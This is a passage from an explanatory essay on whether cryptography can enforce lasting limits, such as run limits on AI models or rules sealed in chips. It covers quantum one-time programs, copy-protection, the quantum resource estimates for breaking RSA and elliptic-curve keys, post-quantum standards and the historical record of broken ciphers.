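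The rest of the one-time program is ordinary software that anyone can copy: a scrambled circuit in which each wire has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. In the simplest version, each input bit has its own device. A user who wants to run the input 01 takes the 0-key from the first device and the 1-key from the second, and can compute exactly one output with them. Copying the software is useless without more keys. Goldwasser and colleagues strengthened this version against users who don't follow the instructions, and extended the idea to programs that run at most k times.

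Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, that nobody can reset the used-bit, and that memory the device never touches never leaks. The last assumption is why they preferred this device to a shielded processor with a counter. A processor uses its secret key at every step, and each use may leak something through its timing or power consumption. A one-time memory never touches the key that the user didn't choose.

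Nobody makes these devices, though. The blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022) explains that one-time programs probably aren't used because this hardware is missing, and describes an attempt to build them with hardware already found in phones and cloud services. *One Time Programs with Limited Memory* (Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2015) does without the special memory, but assumes limits on the device's total memory and on how much data can leak from it. An owner who can copy all the data on the device breaks the second assumption.

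### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Quantum mechanics seems to offer a way to do without trusted hardware, because it forbids a general copying machine. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in the state |0⟩, in the state |1⟩, or in a combination of the two called a superposition. Suppose a machine correctly copies both basic states onto a blank qubit, so that |0⟩|0⟩ becomes |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ becomes |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, which means that what the machine does to the two basic states fixes what it does to any combination of them. Given (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it must therefore produce

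(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

Quantum operations are linear, so a device that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly would turn (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. Two true copies would be (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2, which is a different state. No device can therefore copy every unknown quantum state. This is the no-cloning theorem, and it holds however much computing power the adversary has.

The oldest application is a kind of banknote that Stephen Wiesner proposed around 1970. Each note contains n photons in states that only the bank knows. The chance of forging an extra note that passes the bank's check is at most (3/4)^n, or about 3 in 10 trillion for 100 photons. However, only the bank can check a note. A program is harder to protect because its holder must be able to run it without the bank's secrets.

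Aaronson proposed quantum copy-protection for programs in 2009. The vendor supplies a quantum state with which the buyer can compute a function f as often as they like, but can't prepare a second state that also computes f. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (Aaronson 2011) points out that this can't be secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power, who could search through all possible states for one that works. Copy-protection therefore depends on a computational assumption, just as a public signature does.

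It also can't protect a function that someone can learn from its outputs, and neither could a perfect sealed box. If a program compares the temperature with a secret limit that has 1,024 possible values, ten well-chosen inputs are enough to find the limit, since each output halves the possibilities. Nothing done to the original state could prevent this, because the buyer only used the program as the vendor intended.

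Aaronson proved that learnable functions are the only exception, but only relative to a quantum oracle, an imaginary box that everyone, including attackers, can query but nobody can open. Later researchers proved a similar result with a classical oracle, which computes an ordinary function but accepts queries in superposition. In a real product, someone has to replace the box with code, which the adversary can study.

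In *Secure Software Leasing* (2020), Ananth and La Placa constructed functions that nobody can efficiently learn from their outputs, but that nobody can copy-protect either. Anyone with a working quantum program for one of these functions can convert it into an ordinary program and copy that. The proof assumes that learning with errors is hard for quantum computers and that a quantum version of fully homomorphic encryption exists. It draws on the techniques of Barak and colleagues' counterexample and, like that counterexample, rules out a universal method but leaves particular functions open. *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (2023) lists earlier work on copy-protecting signing, decryption and pseudorandom functions without an oracle.

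Even perfect copy protection would do little to enforce a three-attempt limit, because the holder of the single copy can run it as often as they like.

### Returning or deleting a program

Ananth and La Placa also proposed a weaker guarantee, called secure software leasing. The user gets a quantum state that runs the program and must return it when the lease ends. If the returned state passes the owner's check, the user should no longer be able to run the program. They built a scheme for a narrow class of functions, including password checkers, assuming learning with errors and a type of obfuscation that resists quantum attack. *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (Broadbent, Jeffery and colleagues, 2021) later gave a scheme for a similar class without computational assumptions. In the original definition, however, a pirated copy counts only if it runs under the official procedure.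 This suits a software company whose customers all use the same operating system, but it gives much less protection against an operator who can write a different procedure.

Certified deletion does something similar for encrypted data. The sender puts part of the ciphertext into quantum states. The recipient can measure these states to get the information needed for decryption, or measure them in an incompatible way that destroys this information and produces a certificate. Once the sender has a valid certificate, the recipient can't recover the message even if they later get the key. Certified deletion applies only to data that has been in quantum form all along. AI models and update keys begin as ordinary files, so it can't rule out leftover unprotected copies of them.

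### Quantum programs that run only once

A quantum program that destroyed itself when used would solve the replay problem directly. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, proved that quantum states can't provide this without special hardware, whatever computational assumptions one makes. The attack is easiest to see for a program with a fixed answer to each input, such as one that checks a code:

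1. The attacker runs the program on a guess without measuring anything.
2. They measure only the answer. Since the answer to that guess was certain, measuring it leaves the state unchanged.
3. They run the whole computation backwards, which restores the program to its original state.
4. They repeat this with another guess.

Allowing a one-time program to make small errors doesn't stop an attacker from reusing it. By a lemma of Aaronson's, if an answer has probability 1 − ε, the attacker can recover a state within distance √ε of the original, so reading an answer that is 99.99% certain disturbs the state by at most 1%. The only exceptions to the theorem are trivial programs, such as one that adds a secret number to its input, where a single answer already reveals everything. *Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs* (2017) reports single-photon experiments on programs that are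 allowed to make mistakes, where there is a trade-off between the accuracy of the answers and the number the user can get.

One-time programs are more achievable for functions with random outputs. If the output contains a long random value, reading it collapses the program's quantum state to match that value, and the attacker can no longer undo the run. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formalises this with a definition that allows any number of runs if the attacker undoes them, but doesn't let the attacker keep what they learned from two different inputs. It proves that every randomised function has a program meeting this definition relative to a classical oracle. Without the oracle, it gives a construction for one family of pseudorandom functions, assuming quantum-resistant iO and the hardness of learning with errors. It also shows, again under assumptions,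 that some functions with highly random outputs can't have one-time programs at all when the attacker has real code instead of an oracle. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) proves a similar positive result in a black-box model, for programs including generative AI models. The size of its quantum token doesn't depend on the size of the protected program.

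An AI model's answers often vary in wording but not in content, which is a serious problem for one-time programs. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* that if an attacker can compute a feature of the output that is always the same for a given input, they can extract that feature for many inputs. Suppose a model phrases a recipe differently each time but always names the same main ingredient. An attacker able to run the model on a quantum computer could measure only the ingredient, undo the run and ask about the next recipe. Gupte and colleagues also prove that, if learning with errors is hard for quantum computers, no single method gives every randomised function its best possible one-time protection.

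### Quantum programs with a memory

*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to the replay problem. It defines quantum programs that carry a state from one run to the next and prevent the user from splitting the state or returning to an earlier one. In one example, a company gives a customer limited access to an AI model, which the customer runs locally without contacting the company. The size of the token for k runs grows very slowly with k, so a token for a million runs is not much larger than one for a thousand.

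The construction uses one-shot signatures. Anyone can create a quantum signing key with a public serial number, but signing one message destroys the key, and even its creator can't produce a second signature under the same number. In outline, each step of the program uses up one key and names the serial number of the next, much as each step of Christiano's scheme uses up one set of devices and names another.

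Researchers proposed one-shot signatures in 2020 with a security proof relative to a classical oracle, but retracted the proof after someone found a fatal bug. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) gives a new construction with a correct oracle proof, and the first construction that needs no oracle. The version without an oracle assumes learning with errors and a strong form of iO that withstands quantum attack. This defence against copying therefore depends on the same missing component as Christiano's controller. The scheme in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) signs long messages at once and needs much shorter public keys, but it still depends on that component.

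Liu and colleagues proved their result relative to a classical oracle, and they leave even the right definition for real code to future work. The run-and-undo attack still works when the answer is certain in advance. An operator with a quantum computer big enough to run the whole code checker could measure "wrong", reverse the step and guess again, which would defeat the three-attempt limit.

### Christiano's quantum secret

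Christiano's third design, for protecting a digital person, has the same weakness, and he states it openly. The idea is to replace the trusted device with a small quantum computer that the controller doesn't have to trust:

1. The controller knows 100 functions that are hard to invert. For each one, the quantum computer holds a superposition of two inputs that give the same output.
2. Measuring the superposition gives one of the two inputs, and it is provably hard (under a computational assumption) to find both.
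3. The quantum computer can instead measure in a different way that proves it held the superposition.
4. Before each step, the controller sends encrypted instructions that turn the old secrets into new ones, and demands proof that the change was carried out and can't be reversed.

The first three steps come from existing protocols for checking the work of an untrusted quantum computer. The fourth is a sketch, and Christiano says an expert would need to spend some time on it. He has no proof that the whole idea works, but gives it "at least 85% odds".

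The security argument assumes that the attacker can't run the controller and the person inside it in superposition. Every input they try, and the response that unlocks it, must then exist as ordinary data. Running two different inputs from the same state would give them two responses that nobody should be able to hold at once. But an attacker who can run everything in superposition can rewind the whole process, including the proof that the change was irreversible. Christiano expects that quantum computers with quadrillions of qubits will eventually exist and that their owners could then make many copies of a protected person. Replacing the quantum secret regularly would at least prevent them from reviving older snapshots.

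The protection also begins only once the secret is in place. Anyone with a copy from before then can make any number of copies and set up a separate secret for each.

For a rule that has to last centuries, keeping the quantum state intact may be as hard as guarding it. When Aaronson wrote, laboratories could store a qubit for a few seconds or at most minutes. Error correction can in principle extend this, but somebody has to keep the equipment running. The no-cloning theorem prevents them from keeping a spare copy of the state, so if an accident destroys it, the controller can't take another step.

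## Calculated costs of breaking keys with quantum computers

The signed rule file and Christiano's controller both depend on signatures that an adversary can't forge. Researchers can calculate how large a quantum computer would need to be, and how long it would have to run, to forge the most widely used signatures today. The estimated number of qubits has fallen by a factor of more than 10,000 since 2012. A similar calculation for a 256-bit symmetric key gives a running time far longer than the age of the universe.

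### How Shor's algorithm finds a secret key

An RSA public key contains a number N that is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the secret key. In 1994 Peter Shor discovered a fast way for a quantum computer to find them. His algorithm finds how often a certain sequence of numbers repeats, and ordinary arithmetic does the rest. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, give an example with N = 77:

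1. Pick a number that shares no factor with 77, such as 18. Take its successive powers, keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The sequence starts 18, 16, 57.
2. Find the first power that leaves a remainder of 1. This is 18^30, after which the sequence repeats, so the period is 30.
3. Take the power halfway along, 18^15, which leaves 43.
4. Since 43² also leaves 1, 77 divides 43² − 1, which equals 42 × 44. It divides neither 42 nor 44 alone, so each must contain one of its prime factors. The greatest common divisor of 42 and 77 is 7, and that of 44 and 77 is 11.

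If the period is odd, or the halfway power leaves a remainder of N − 1, the attacker picks another starting number. A randomly chosen number works at least half the time.

Only step 2 is hard, because for a 2,048-bit N the period can be hundreds of digits long and ordinary computers have no fast way to find it. In Shor's original version, a quantum computer holds all exponents up to about N² in superposition and computes their remainders at once. Reading the result immediately would give one random exponent and its remainder, which is useless. The machine therefore first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which cancels out most possible readings and leaves those close to whole-number multiples of M/r, where M is the number of exponents and r is the period. An ordinary computer can then work out r from a few such readings.

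Elliptic-curve keys have a similar weakness. The secret key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q that the owner gets by adding together d copies of a fixed point G. The quantum computer calculates aG − bQ for many pairs (a, b) in superposition. Because Q = dG, adding d to a and 1 to b leaves the result unchanged. For example, if d is 5, the pairs (7, 2) and (12, 3) give the same point. The computer then uses the Fourier transform to find d from this repetition.

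According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), the best known attack on an elliptic-curve key using an ordinary computer takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys. A 256-bit key therefore takes about 2^128 steps to break. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026) give about 2^112 steps in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*. On a quantum computer, the number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows only as about the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight. Designers therefore can't protect a system for long by using longer keys.

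The uncertainty is mostly about the quantum computer, since there is little doubt that the factoring algorithm works. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) includes a theorem that, under a mild condition on the primes, a program given only a 2,048-bit number returns one of its prime factors with probability at least 0.99.

### Physical and logical qubits

A physical qubit is a single device, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped atom. The attack estimates typically assume that each one makes an error about once in a thousand operations, which would ruin a computation with billions of steps. A logical qubit spreads one qubit's information over many physical qubits so that the machine can repeatedly check for errors and correct them.

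The most studied error-correction method, the surface code, uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits for each logical one, where d is the code's distance. A larger distance makes errors rarer. At a distance of 25, each logical qubit takes 1,249 physical ones. Newer codes pack many logical qubits into one block. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a block of 5,278 physical qubits that holds 1,480 logical ones, not counting the extra qubits needed for checking and computing. These newer codes require links between qubits that are not neighbours, and they make it harder to work out which errors have occurred.

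Running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and it is among the slowest operations on an error-corrected machine.

### How the estimates fell

Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019 and 1 million in 2025. The last drop came from better algorithms and error correction. One change was to compute the repeating sequence approximately instead of exactly. When researchers first proposed this in 2024, it saved qubits but took 1,000 times more operations. Google's team reduced that to about twice as many.

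In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture*, by Webster, Berent and colleagues, replaced the surface code with one of the denser codes and brought the estimate below 100,000 qubits. Pappalardo and colleagues, mostly from the French company Alice & Bob, reduced it to 22,593 in October by assuming a different device. Their "cat qubit" stores information in an electromagnetic field in a way that makes bit flips, one of the two basic types of error, very rare. The machine then has to correct only the other type.

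Two estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break 256-bit elliptic-curve keys appeared in March 2026. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, mostly at Google, considered fast superconducting machines in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). Cain and colleagues, at the company Oratomic and at Caltech, considered slower machines that use atoms held by lasers and can move them next to each other as needed. One round of error checking takes about a microsecond in the first design and a millisecond in the second. Cain and colleagues estimate that running times vary by a factor of about 100 and that the fastest is 10 days, so the smallest design would probably take a few years.

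| Key | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% error rate, microsecond rounds |
| RSA-2048 | Google, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | About a month | The same, with links between non-neighbours |
| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips |
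| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues | Under 500,000 | Minutes | 0.1% error rate, microsecond rounds |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues | About 10,000 | Probably years | Atoms, millisecond rounds |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues | About 26,000 | About 10 days | Atoms, millisecond rounds |
| 256-bit curve | Pappalardo and colleagues | 29,588 | About an hour | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips |

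The smallest qubit counts require the most demanding hardware. The cat-qubit design needs each qubit to go about 100 years between bit flips, but Alice & Bob has reported an average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If the company reached about an hour, the RSA attack would take about 45,000 qubits. Webster and colleagues' design needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month on slow hardware with millisecond rounds and a 0.1% error rate. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that identifying errors in the denser codes currently takes 30 to 100 milliseconds, which would slow the machine considerably. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, objects that the million-qubit estimate assumes every qubit on the chip works.

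These are reasons to expect a real machine to be larger than the estimates suggest, but each estimate covers one attack, and somebody may find another that needs fewer resources. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to avoid giving attackers the details, and published only a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist and have the stated size. Żarski and colleagues report that by June 2026 another group had openly published a construction needing similar resources for the main step. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants in a later public contest to improve that step reduced the product of its qubit and Toffoli gate counts by 86%. Żarski and colleagues describe this progress as partly AI-assisted. For RSA, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to find more efficient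 circuits.

Guang and colleagues prove a limit on how much an adversary with a small quantum computer can gain by splitting the attack into many short runs of the usual type. If a run uses S different exponent values and the curve has r points, it reveals at most log₂(1 + (S − 1)/r) bits of the key. On Bitcoin's curve r is about 2^256, so a run with 2^200 values reveals less than 2^-55 of a bit. If the attacker fixes the runs in advance and allows ten times the total computation of a normal attack, splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86. The researchers' best design reaches a factor of 3.87 by also making the arithmetic more efficient. The theorem doesn't cover every possible quantum attack.

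### How far existing machines are from this

Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reports that Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios made about five errors per million rounds while storing a logical qubit, compared with 772 for Google's 105-qubit Willow. Errors are more common in computation than in storage. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) gives about 70 errors per million simple operations between two of Helios's logical qubits.

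One version of Google's attack on elliptic-curve keys takes up to 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. Any qubit can fail during any gate, so there are about 10^11 chances for an error, and a single error can spoil the result. Even at Helios's error rate for storage, there would be more than 500,000 errors. However, each increase in code distance on Helios cut the error rate by a factor of about 12. From this trend, Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could hold 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. At the same ratio, 1,200 logical qubits would take 360,000 physical qubits.

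Experiments with more logical qubits have run far shorter computations than an attack needs. IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates, according to UA.News' *IBM completes complex quantum computation in 15 minutes*. A T gate is a smaller operation than a Toffoli gate, and an attack on a curve needs tens of millions of Toffoli gates. Cain and colleagues note that experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but haven't yet computed with one that large.

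Specialists disagree about how much the recent results show. Quantinuum (2026) says its planned error-corrected computer, Apollo, will be available by 2029. In the same release, Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the work, says he thinks a scaled-up version could do useful error-corrected computation with fewer than a million physical qubits. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech told *New Scientist* that it is not yet clear whether error rates will stay as low during more complex operations. Pappalardo and colleagues, whose company sells the technology, expect 2,048-bit RSA to become a practical test for quantum computers in "a few years".

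An RSA or elliptic-curve signature can't protect a rule until 2300, whether a large quantum computer is built in 2032 or 2090. The rule would be safe only if such computers turned out to be impossible to build or nobody ever bothered to build one, and the steady improvement in error correction makes both look unlikely.

### Why Grover's search gives only a square-root gain

A good symmetric cipher has no known repeating pattern for Shor's algorithm to find, so a quantum attacker has to search for the key using the method Lov Grover published in 1996.

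Suppose there are only 16 possible keys. The machine starts with all of them in superposition, each with an amplitude of 1/4. The amplitude is a number whose square gives the probability of reading that key, so each has a 1 in 16 chance. The machine then repeats two operations:

1. It tests all the keys in superposition and reverses the sign of the correct key's amplitude.
2. It reflects every amplitude about the average, which makes the correct one larger and the others smaller.

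After one round the correct key has an amplitude of 11/16 and a probability of 47%. After three rounds the probability is 96%. A fourth round would overshoot and reduce it to about 58%. Trying the keys one by one would take eight or nine attempts on average.

With K possible keys, each round of the search at first adds about 2/√K to the correct key's amplitude, so the search takes roughly √K rounds. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum method that only tests keys can do substantially better. For a 256-bit key, √K is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At one round per nanosecond, the search would take about 10^22 years, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. A real search would be far slower, because each round has to run the entire cipher and a single error check takes a microsecond in the fastest designs.

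Adding more quantum computers speeds up the search only slowly. If an attacker divides the keys among M ordinary computers, the search finishes M times sooner. With M quantum computers, it finishes only √M times sooner, because each machine's search time is proportional to the square root of the number of keys it receives. A trillion quantum computers would reduce 10^22 years to 10^16 years. Finishing within a century would take about 10^40 machines. If someone turned the whole Earth into that many machines, each would have about 10 billion atoms, fewer than a bacterium.

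A 128-bit key has a much smaller margin. Grover's search takes 2^64 steps, which would take one machine 585 years at a nanosecond per step. With 10,000 machines, it could finish in under six years. At a more realistic millisecond per step, one machine would need about 600 million years. Nobody knows how fast these machines will be in three centuries, and a 256-bit key takes hardly more computation to use. Żarski and colleagues report that several agencies recommend 256-bit AES, a standard symmetric cipher, for long-term secrecy.

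### Does physics rule out brute force?

According to a well-known argument, no ordinary computer could ever count through 2^256 keys, because it would run out of energy. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If trying a key erases just one bit and the computer is as cold as deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, trying all 2^256 keys would use about 3 × 10^54 joules. The sun would take about 2.5 × 10^20 years to put out that much energy.

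The same argument does not rule out breaking a 128-bit key. At room temperature, the minimum energy for 2^128 erasures is about 10^18 joules, which is as much energy as the world uses in 14 hours.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, by undoing its intermediate results instead of erasing them. Such a machine has no fixed minimum energy per step. Nobody has built one that could search for keys on this scale, but somebody might over several centuries. The energy argument is therefore weaker than people often suggest.

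Trying every key would still take too long. Searching 2^256 keys in a century would require about 4 × 10^58 ordinary machines, each testing a billion keys per second, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. These calculations all assume that the attacker has to search for the key, but a mathematical flaw in the cipher could provide a shortcut.

### What this would do to a sealed rule

Suppose a chip uses a built-in elliptic-curve public key to check that software carries the developer's signature, runs only software that passes, and doesn't let the operator edit the check. Once a large enough quantum computer exists, an adversary can use Shor's algorithm to compute the developer's private key from the public key, then sign a file with looser rules. The chip will accept the file because the signature is exactly what the developer would have produced. The attack works for as long as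 the chip accepts that key.

Babbush and colleagues note that elliptic-curve signatures protect software and firmware updates and the operating systems that machines load at startup. Google counts public keys fixed in hardware among the most urgent to replace.

Even if the developer has destroyed the update key, a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could calculate it again from the public key. Babbush and colleagues describe the same danger for abandoned bitcoin, whose owners have lost their keys and can't move the coins to a safer scheme.

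An adversary can't use Shor's algorithm to forge a signed update for a chip that has no update key. Instead of using a key, the manufacturer can store the hash of the permitted rule file in the chip, which then refuses any file with a different hash. With a 256-bit hash, an adversary using Grover's search would need about 2^128 steps to find a file with laxer rules and the same hash. This design also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake in the rules.

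Christiano's controller checks only the signatures on its own saved states, so it could replace public-key signatures with a 256-bit message authentication code and keep the key inside the obfuscated program. The obfuscation would then be the part vulnerable to quantum computers, since the best-founded schemes rely on pairings.

Encrypted data that an adversary has already saved is also at risk, even if a strong symmetric cipher protects it. For example, a developer might encrypt a model's weights with a 256-bit symmetric key, encrypt that key with RSA, and send both to a hospital. An adversary who records both transmissions could wait for a machine that breaks RSA, recover the key, and decrypt the weights, which might give them an unprotected copy of the model.

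### Standards meant to resist quantum attack

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on lattice problems related to learning with errors. NIST has also selected HQC, which uses a different kind of mathematics, as a second method for agreeing on keys. FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme, was not final at the end of September 2026.

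"Quantum-resistant" schemes are those for which the best known attacks need too much computing power to be practical. Żarski and colleagues stress that the term does not mean that anyone has proved the schemes secure. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that quantum attacks on the replacements deserve as much study as Shor's algorithm has had, because people can't reasonably trust the new schemes until experts have tried hard to break them.

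SLH-DSA depends only on a hash function, which makes it the most conservative choice for a signature that has to last. It builds on an idea that Leslie Lamport published in the 1970s:

1. The signer chooses 256 pairs of random secrets and publishes the hash of each secret.
2. To sign a file, the signer computes its 256-bit hash. For each bit, they reveal the first secret of the pair if the bit is 0, and the second if it is 1.
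3. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed secrets and comparing the results with the published list.

A forger who wants to sign a different file needs at least one secret that the signer never revealed, unless the two files have the same hash. The forger would have to find an input that produces the published hash of that secret, which takes about 2^128 steps with Grover's search. Shor's algorithm does not help, because the problem has no hidden period for it to find.

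The signer can safely use each set of secrets only once. If the hashes were three bits long, signing files with hashes 010 and 101 would reveal all six secrets, and anyone could then sign anything. Christiano's one-secret-of-two devices rely on hardware to prevent this, but here the signer has to avoid reusing the secrets.

Practical schemes combine many one-time keys in a tree of hashes and use the top hash as the public key. Two older standards, LMS and XMSS, require the signer to track which keys have been used. A signer who restores an old backup may use a key twice, so rewinding can also hurt the defender. SLH-DSA avoids this record-keeping by choosing at random from an enormous number of keys, each of which can safely sign a few files. Its signatures are about 8 to 50 kilobytes long, compared with 64 bytes for a typical elliptic-curve signature. That size isn't a problem for a developer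 who signs a new rule file once a decade, though it is a nuisance for a website that signs thousands of times per second.

Hash-based signatures rely on the fewest assumptions because they need only a secure hash function, which almost every practical scheme already needs to hash the file before signing it. If an adversary could find two files with the same hash, they could get a signature on the harmless one and attach it to the other, regardless of how the signature itself works. A lattice signature also needs its lattice problem to remain hard to solve.

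According to Google, the first public draft of NIST's transition report would deprecate quantum-vulnerable schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives 2029 as Google's own target for the transition. Google expects signatures to be harder to replace than encryption because signature keys tend to last longer and are used in many different places. A chip cannot meet either timetable if its manufacturer has permanently fixed an elliptic-curve update key in it, because no one can install a new key.

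## The record of ciphers and signatures under attack

Nobody can calculate how much computation an undiscovered attack would take, so the best guide to how long a post-quantum scheme will last is the record of earlier schemes. Academics began publicly trying to break modern ciphers about fifty years ago, when the US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), so that record covers only a small part of the time a permanent rule would have to last.

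### How long schemes have lasted

RSA-129 in the table is a single 129-digit challenge number, not a scheme. SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK were candidates for NIST's post-quantum standards but never became standards, so their first date is when their designers proposed them. Deciding which weakness was the first serious one takes some judgement.

| Scheme | Purpose | Adopted or proposed | First serious weakness | Practical break |
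|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Symmetric cipher, 56-bit key | 1977 | 1992 | 1997–98 |
| RSA-129 | Factoring challenge, with a prediction of 40 quadrillion years | 1977 | 1981 (a faster factoring method) | 1994 |
| MD5 | Hash function | 1992 | 1996 | 2004 |
| SHA-1 | Hash function | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 |
| Rainbow | Signature | 2005 | 2020 | 2022 |
| SIKE | Key agreement | 2017 | 2022 | 2022 |
| HAWK | Signature | 2022 | 2026 | 2026, for a small test size only |
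| AES | Symmetric cipher | 2001 | 2011 (saves a factor of about 4) | None |

Warning that a scheme is weak helps only if someone can still replace it, and the amount of warning has varied widely. Users of SHA-1 had twelve years between the first serious weakness and a practical attack, and users of MD5 had eight. The attack on SIKE came with almost no warning. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition in July 2022, and within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core.

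### Faster machines, new mathematics and bad code

Faster hardware broke DES. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find its 56-bit key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000. It tried 90 billion keys per second and found the right one in 56 hours. Designers can foresee this kind of break and prevent it with a longer key.

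Faster computers and better mathematics together broke RSA-129. Martin Gardner published the challenge in *Scientific American*, with an estimate by Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 in eight months using the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981. However, Rivest's estimate was far too high even for the methods of its time. The paper that introduced RSA gave an estimate of 3.8 billion years for a 200-digit number, which is much harder to factor.

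New mathematics was the main reason MD5, SHA-1, Rainbow and SIKE became insecure. MD5 produces 128-bit hashes, so finding two files with the same hash should take about 2^64 attempts. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a much faster method in 2004, and a laptop can now do it in seconds. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, espionage malware whose makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft certificate and disguise the malware as a genuine Windows update.

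MD5 has held up much better against an attacker who has to match the hash of a file that already exists. The best published method still takes about 2^123 steps on an ordinary computer, though Grover's search would reduce the work to about 2^64 steps on a quantum computer. A chip that had stored the MD5 hash of one permitted rule file in 1992 would therefore still be safe from ordinary computers, as long as the adversary did not help write the file. This is evidence for fixing a rule by its hash and having no update key.

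A coding error can make a sound scheme insecure. Between 2006 and 2008, a mistaken edit in the Debian version of Linux left its key generator with only 32,768 possible keys for each key type and length on a given kind of processor. A 2,048-bit RSA key made on such a machine therefore offered 15 bits of security.

### Why nobody can prove that a scheme will last

Such a proof would have to settle whether P equals NP, one of the main open questions in mathematics. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently.

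Anyone can check a signature efficiently, so the problem of finding a valid one is in NP. If P = NP, some efficient algorithm can compute a valid signature on any file from the public key alone. A proof that no such algorithm exists would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP.

Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that a signature scheme is secure. It would mean that some NP problems are hard for some inputs, but a signature scheme needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to break. The proof would also apply only as inputs grow without limit, while a real key has a fixed size.

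To guarantee 128-bit security, someone would have to prove that every possible attack takes about 2^128 steps. Existing proofs don't come close. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved the best general lower bound for circuits that solve an explicitly described NP problem, which is about 3.1 logic gates per input bit, or about 800 gates for a 256-bit input. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that if strong pseudorandom functions exist, a broad family of proof techniques can't establish the large lower bounds that cryptography needs. The existence of good ciphers would therefore rule out many of the obvious ways to prove them secure.

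### Attacks that turned out to be wrong

Confidence in an unproved assumption can change within days. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm that he said could efficiently solve learning with errors for certain parameters. It didn't apply directly to the schemes NIST had chosen, but it suggested that the problem underneath them might be easy for a quantum computer. For eight days specialists could neither confirm the attack nor explain why it couldn't work. Then Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the algorithm's ninth step. Chen acknowledged the error and said he didn't know how to repair it.

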